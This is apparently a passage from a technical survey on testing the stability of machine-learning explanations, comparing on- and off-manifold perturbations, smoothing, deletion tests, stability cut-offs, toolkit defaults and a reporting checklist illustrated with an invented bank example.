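Vu, Mai and Thai (2025) recommend in *EMaP* that explainers perturb inputs perpendicular to the manifold, because such noise better preserves the shape of the data as a whole. This seems to contradict the case for staying on the manifold.

Distortion here is half the largest change in the distance between any two data points when every point moves by the same small distance $r$. Suppose two points are 1 apart and $r = 0.1$. Moving them directly away from each other makes them 1.2 apart, so the distortion is 0.1. Moving them in opposite directions perpendicular to the line between them makes them $\sqrt{1.04} \approx 1.02$ apart, so the distortion is about 0.01.

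The theorem covers small perturbations of data in a flat subspace. For any perpendicular perturbation, it guarantees that some perturbation along the subspace distorts the data at least as much. This result concerns the worst case, but Vu and colleagues also compared average distortion, using a different measure based on features such as gaps and loops. Perpendicular noise distorted the data less on three tabular and two image datasets.

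A stability test needs each neighbour to be a plausible input, and perpendicular perturbations can preserve the shape of the whole set without ensuring that. For example, if we lift every point of a flat sheet by 0.1, the distances between points stay the same and the distortion is zero, but no point is still on the sheet.

The paper exposes a weakness in treating tangent steps as on-manifold. In one example, the data form a C, and the model's output rises from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. A step along the tangent at either end can move a point into the gap, where there are no data and the output jumps between its extremes. A tester who samples along tangents should check that the sampled points have not gone past the edge of the data.

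Vu and colleagues also give a reason similar to Janzing's for querying off-manifold points. If all the data lie on a line and a classifier's boundary crosses it, an explainer can find where the boundary crosses by querying points on the line, but it has to query points off the line to find the angle.

The EMaP algorithm adds perpendicular noise around the explained input and around sample points from each class, then weights the queries by distance in a low-dimensional map of the data. When used inside LIME, it found more of the words that a text classifier used. On two image sets, it had the lowest infidelity of the explainers that did not need access to the model's internals. Classifiers trained to recognise an explainer's queries were also worse at detecting EMaP's than ordinary LIME's.

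Some of these gains may come from the sample points and the new distances, so the gains do not isolate the effect of perturbation direction. They are still evidence against a rule that explainers should never query off-manifold inputs. Property 4 concerns the tester's neighbours, and Vu and colleagues did not measure how much EMaP's explanations change from one neighbour to the next.

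## What the choice of neighbourhood means for judging explainers

An on-manifold test measures how much an explanation varies across inputs that the model is likely to receive in use. An off-manifold test measures how much it varies when the input contains sensor noise or errors, or is unlike the training data in some other way. An explainer can do well on one test and badly on the other, so a tester should decide which kind of input matters before comparing explainers.

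### Matching the test to the use

Suppose a bank has to tell refused applicants the main reason for the refusal. The bank needs to know whether similar applicants would get similar reasons, which an on-manifold test measures. Random noise can produce inputs that the bank's application form would reject, such as 2.07 missed payments, and a low stability score under that noise could come entirely from those inputs.

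A hospital that explains a classifier's readings of X-rays needs an off-manifold test, because two exposures of the same patient differ by detector noise, which is mostly perpendicular to the manifold of clean images. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, argue for such tests because noise in real environments can greatly change the attribution maps of similar images. The test's noise should be the same size as the detector's. If the detector's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel, test noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves the image about five times as far as the detector's noise does.

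Off-manifold tests can also find behaviour that the model shows only on unusual inputs. Suppose two models are the same except that one adds $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n-0.05)$ to its output, where $n$ is the distance from the manifold. For all inputs less than 0.05 from the manifold, the models have identical outputs and gradients. An explainer that queries only those inputs therefore returns the same explanations for both models, and no number of on-manifold neighbours can tell them apart. A step of 0.1 off the manifold changes the second model's gradient and reveals the difference. (An explainer whose own queries leave the manifold might also reveal it.)

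An auditor checking a model for hidden behaviour needs off-manifold inputs, but random noise may not be enough. If the behaviour appears only when an image contains a particular pattern of pixels, random noise will almost never produce that pattern, so the auditor has to search for it.

### When an explanation should change

A constant explainer gives every input the same explanation, so it gets a perfect stability score in any neighbourhood. For the credit model, it could return each feature's average attribution over all applicants, which any one applicant might find reasonable.

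Kamath and colleagues cite the view that explanations of similar inputs should not vary much unless the model's prediction changes drastically. Suppose a model refuses loans to anyone with three or more missed payments and decides other cases by income. An applicant with two missed payments is approved because of a high income, while a similar applicant with three is refused because of the missed payments. An explainer that named income both times would be more stable, but it would give the second applicant the wrong reason.

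Explanations can also change at a class boundary simply because the explainer switches which class it explains. In a two-class model, the probabilities sum to 1, so the gradient of one is the negative of the other. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 0.51 chance of repaying and a neighbouring point a 0.49 chance. If the explainer always explains the predicted class, the signs of all the attributions reverse between the two, and Spearman's coefficient for the signed attributions is close to −1 even if the model behaves almost the same way at both points.

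Explaining the same class for both inputs avoids this. The class filter avoids it too, but also discards neighbours for which the reason really has changed, such as the applicant with three missed payments.

Another option, proposed by Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), is to measure the change in the explanation relative to the change in the model's input, internal representation or output. The output version allows an explanation to change more when the prediction changes more. But an explainer that always returns the same explanation gets the best possible value on all three measures, so none of them can replace a test of faithfulness.

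### Stability and faithfulness

Making an explanation more stable can either increase or reduce its faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a possible trade-off between the two and cites evidence that averaging explanations over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, averaging improves both stability and faithfulness.

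The theorem uses infidelity, their squared-error measure of unfaithfulness. For an explainer smoothed by averaging its explanations over nearby points, they show that

$$\text{infidelity after smoothing} \;\le\; \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \text{average infidelity nearby before smoothing}$$

$C_1$ is small if the model responds to a perturbation in nearly the same way at all the nearby points, compared with the size of the explainer's errors. $C_2$ is at most 1, and it is small if the explainer's errors at different points cancel out. With $C_1 = 0.01$ and $C_2 = 0.5$, the factor is 0.625, so smoothing reduces infidelity by at least 37.5% relative to the nearby average. With $C_1 = 0.09$, the factor is 1.25 and the theorem guarantees no improvement. (The paper states the condition as $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt2$, but the factor is positive only if $C_1$ is below 1/4.)

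A single ReLU shows how smoothing can go wrong. At $x = 0.1$ its slope is 1. Averaging the slope over all points within 0.5 gives 0.6, because 40% of those points are below zero, where the slope is 0. The average changes more gradually with $x$, but it understates how much a small change to this input affects the output.

In the experiments by Yeh and colleagues, smoothing helped less on photographs than on handwritten digits. These are their results for the gradient multiplied by the input, where lower is better in every column:

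| Images | Max-sensitivity before | After smoothing | Infidelity before | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

On CIFAR-10, the explanations became more faithful but not more stable. On ImageNet, they became much more stable but hardly more faithful.

Yeh and colleagues also asked 16 people to use explanations to work out whether a classifier relied on an image or on its caption. People were right 47% of the time with plain gradients and 50% with smoothed gradients, the same as guessing. They were right 88% of the time with an explanation designed to minimise infidelity for this task. Smoothing had lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but not enough to help people find the right answer.

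Gan and colleagues use medians instead of means because a few extreme values can shift a mean. They make many noisy copies of the input, explain each one, and calculate a confidence interval for each feature's median attribution. They then average the attributions that fall inside the interval. With ten copies, the interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest value contains the true median about 98% of the time for any continuous distribution. For image explainers, this method changed faithfulness only slightly at the original input but greatly increased it across noisy copies.

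Smoothing partly shifts the explanation from describing the model's behaviour at one input to describing its typical behaviour nearby. This may be why SmoothGrad was stable but unfaithful in the experiments by Kiourti and colleagues.

Gaussian smoothing of images averages mostly over off-manifold points, and a test with random noise measures stability at similar points. A large gain from smoothing on such a test may therefore not carry over to realistic neighbours.

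Bhusal and colleagues smoothed the model's internal feature maps instead of its explanations. Adding this to adversarial training made explanations more stable under noise and improved Relative Output Stability, which adversarial training alone had worsened. Faithfulness stayed about the same or improved, but they measured it by removing important pixels, which also produces off-manifold inputs.

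### Deleting features creates unfamiliar inputs

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. If the explanation is faithful, accuracy should fall a lot. But a photograph with black patches is unlike the training images, so accuracy may fall for that reason rather than because important information is missing.

Remove And Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, deals with this by training a new model on images from which the pixels the explainer marked as important have already been removed. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) object in *F-Fidelity* that the tester has to train a new model for each explainer, and that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If an explainer correctly marks a dog's ears, for example, the new model can learn to recognise dogs from ear-shaped holes.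 Its accuracy then stays high, and the explainer appears to have marked the wrong pixels.

F-Fidelity instead fine-tunes one copy of the model on images with randomly chosen parts removed, without using any explanation. The deletion test then removes a random part of the area the explainer marked, but never more than fine-tuning removed. Suppose fine-tuning removed up to 10% of an image's 1,024 pixels, and an explanation marks 512 pixels as important. A tester who wanted to remove half of the marked pixels, 256, would have to stop at 102.

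To check the method, Zheng and colleagues took explanations and replaced increasing shares of them with noise, so they knew the correct order from best to worst. They measured how well each deletion test recovered this order on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In the table, a score of −1 means the correct order and +1 means the exact reverse. SmoothGrad-Squared averages squared gradients over noisy copies, and GradCAM uses a late layer of the network to find important regions.

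| Deletion test | SmoothGrad-Squared | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| Random partial deletion, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

For GradCAM, plain deletion and ROAR mostly gave better scores to the noisier explanations. F-Fidelity did much better but still did not rank the explanations perfectly.

Fine-tuning on images with missing parts makes such images part of the model's training distribution, which is enough for a deletion test even though the images remain unrealistic. However, the test uses the fine-tuned copy, while the explanations are for the original model, and the two may rely on different features.

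A model trained on inputs with missing features avoids this mismatch. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) train Steerling-8B to fill in masked words, so masked text is a normal input for the model.

A tester could also fine-tune the model on noisy inputs before a stability test, so that noisy neighbours resemble its training data. But the test would then measure the stability of explanations for the fine-tuned model, which might behave differently from the one in use.

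### Cut-offs depend on the generator

Vascotto and colleagues use stability scores to decide which explanations to trust. They first score every input in the validation set. For a new input, they compute its own score and also predict a score from its nearest neighbours in the validation set, seven by default. They then compare both numbers with a cut-off, which is 0.80 by default:

- If both are at least 0.80, the input is robust.
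- If its own score is at least 0.80 but the predicted score is lower, it is uncertain.
- If its own score is below 0.80, it is non-robust.

An applicant with a score of 0.86 whose neighbours average 0.74 would count as uncertain. The idea is that a high score deserves less trust when similar inputs have low scores. With medoid neighbourhoods and the ensemble of explainers, 63% of the Adult test points were robust, 7% uncertain and 30% non-robust.

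However, a score of 0.80 does not mean the same thing for every generator. Vascotto and colleagues also chose cut-offs for each data set, based on how the share of robust points falls as the cut-off rises. For the ensemble they list:

| Data set | Cut-off with medoids | Cut-off with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| HELOC | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Ocean | 0.65 | 0.75 |

A HELOC applicant with a score of 0.60 would pass the cut-off for random noise but not the one for medoids. On the ocean data, the cut-off for noise is higher than the one for medoids, so testers cannot convert a cut-off from one generator to the other by adding a fixed amount. The neighbour check has the same limitation, so the validation scores and the new score must come from the same generator.

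The explainer also matters. At a cut-off of 0.80, 62% of the cancer patients were robust with the ensemble, but all were robust with the mean of the same three explainers.

It is also unclear how closely the classes track trustworthiness. On HELOC, the three networks agreed on 82% of the points with scores of at least 0.80 and on only 56% of the others. On the beans data they agreed on about 95% of the points in both groups, so a low score did not indicate more disagreement. A tester could use results like these to choose the cut-off, for example as the lowest score above which networks disagree on at most 5% of validation points. The tester would have to repeat the calculation for each generator, explainer and data set, and might find that no cut-off is useful on data like the beans.

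### Why Property 4 cannot validate a stability score

Vascotto and colleagues take the higher medoid scores as evidence that their stability measure satisfies Property 4 and is therefore sound. The argument is circular because it assumes that explanations are more stable on the manifold, which the comparison was supposed to test.

A useless measure can satisfy Property 4. Suppose a measure ignores the explanations and gives each neighbour a score of $1/(1+D)$, where $D$ is its distance from the manifold. On-manifold neighbourhoods would always score higher, but the scores would contain no information about the explainer.

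An accurate measure can also fail. In the earlier quadratic model with $a=4$, $b=1$ and $c=1$, a step along the manifold changes the gradient about three times as much as an equal step off it, so a measure of gradient change should show less stability on the manifold.

A better check uses models for which the tester can calculate the correct result. These should include some models whose explanations are more stable on the manifold and some whose explanations are more stable off it. If a measure gets both kinds right, the tester can then use it to find out whether Property 4 holds on real data.

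### What toolkits do by default

Many testers use a software library instead of writing their own generator, and the default settings then determine which kind of test they run. Captum, which Vascotto and colleagues used to compute attributions, includes a max-sensitivity function. Captum's *Metrics* documentation gives the function's defaults as ten noisy copies of each input, with noise of at most 0.02 in either direction in each entry. The function draws this noise uniformly and divides the change in the explanation by the size of the original explanation. It has no setting for a class filter.

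In Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, the function for average sensitivity adds uniform noise to 200 copies of the input, with a bound of 0.2, ten times Captum's bound. By default, it keeps neighbours whose predicted class has changed. The library's function for relative input stability, a related measure, instead returns no score by default if the prediction changes.

By default, neither library constrains neighbours to the data manifold. On standardised tables, a bound of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation. If the table has one-hot columns, the noise can turn "rents" from (1, 0) into, say, (0.91, 0.13), which is not a valid category. Both libraries accept a custom perturbation function, so users can substitute a medoid generator or a learned model.

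Anyone who reports a score from these libraries should give the version and the settings actually used. The documentation for average sensitivity in Quantus, for example, lists uniform noise in the function's definition but Gaussian noise in the description below it.

### A reporting protocol

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions, because the results depend on assumptions that authors often leave out. One of those assumptions is which perturbed inputs count as local. For stability tests, the problems described so far suggest reporting the following:

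1. Scores for an on-manifold and an off-manifold neighbourhood, with the same number of neighbours and the same step lengths. There should be at least two lengths.
2. The retention rate, which is the share of neighbours that keep the original's predicted class, and the scores with and without the class filter.
3. The distance of each neighbourhood from the data, for example from a plane fitted to nearby real points.
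4. Checks on the generator, including whether a classifier can tell its neighbours from real inputs and how many directions they cover.
5. The results of a constant explainer on the same stability and faithfulness tests, as a baseline.

The numbers in the following example are invented. A bank compares explainers A and B on 400 applicants, with 50 neighbours of each kind at step lengths of 0.1 and 0.2. Both kinds of neighbour cover four directions. At a length of 0.2, the neighbourhoods have these properties:

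| | On-manifold | Off-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Retention rate | 97% | 92% |
| Average distance from the fitted plane | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy of a classifier separating neighbours from real applicants | 53% | 86% |

The classifier does little better than chance on the on-manifold neighbours but easily recognises the others, so the generators seem to be working as intended. The next table gives the average Spearman scores without a class filter, and each explanation is for the class predicted for the original applicant. The last column gives infidelity (lower is better), measured with on-manifold perturbations.

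| Explainer | On, 0.1 | On, 0.2 | Off, 0.1 | Off, 0.2 | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.1 |

The constant explainer has the best stability scores, but its infidelity rules it out. A and B are about equally faithful, so the bank can choose between them on stability. A is more stable on the manifold and B is more stable off it, at both step lengths. With the class filter, the scores rise slightly but the order stays the same.

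The bank could draw the wrong conclusion about B if the step lengths did not match. B is more stable on the manifold at equal lengths, but it would look more stable off the manifold if the bank compared its score of 0.84 for on-manifold steps of 0.2 with its score of 0.88 for off-manifold steps of 0.1.

The bank should check that the difference between A and B is not due to chance. With on-manifold perturbations of length 0.2, A leads B by 0.07. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.20 across the 400 applicants, the standard error of the mean difference is $0.20/\sqrt{400} = 0.01$, so the lead is seven standard errors.

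Which explainer is better for the bank depends on how often its records contain errors. If a share $p$ of them have errors similar to the off-manifold steps of 0.2, and the rest vary like the on-manifold steps, the expected scores are

$$\text{A: } 0.91 - 0.29p \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.84 - 0.05p$$

These are equal when $p$ is about 29%. A bank with validated online forms should choose A, while one that scans handwritten forms and gets errors in a third of its records should choose B.
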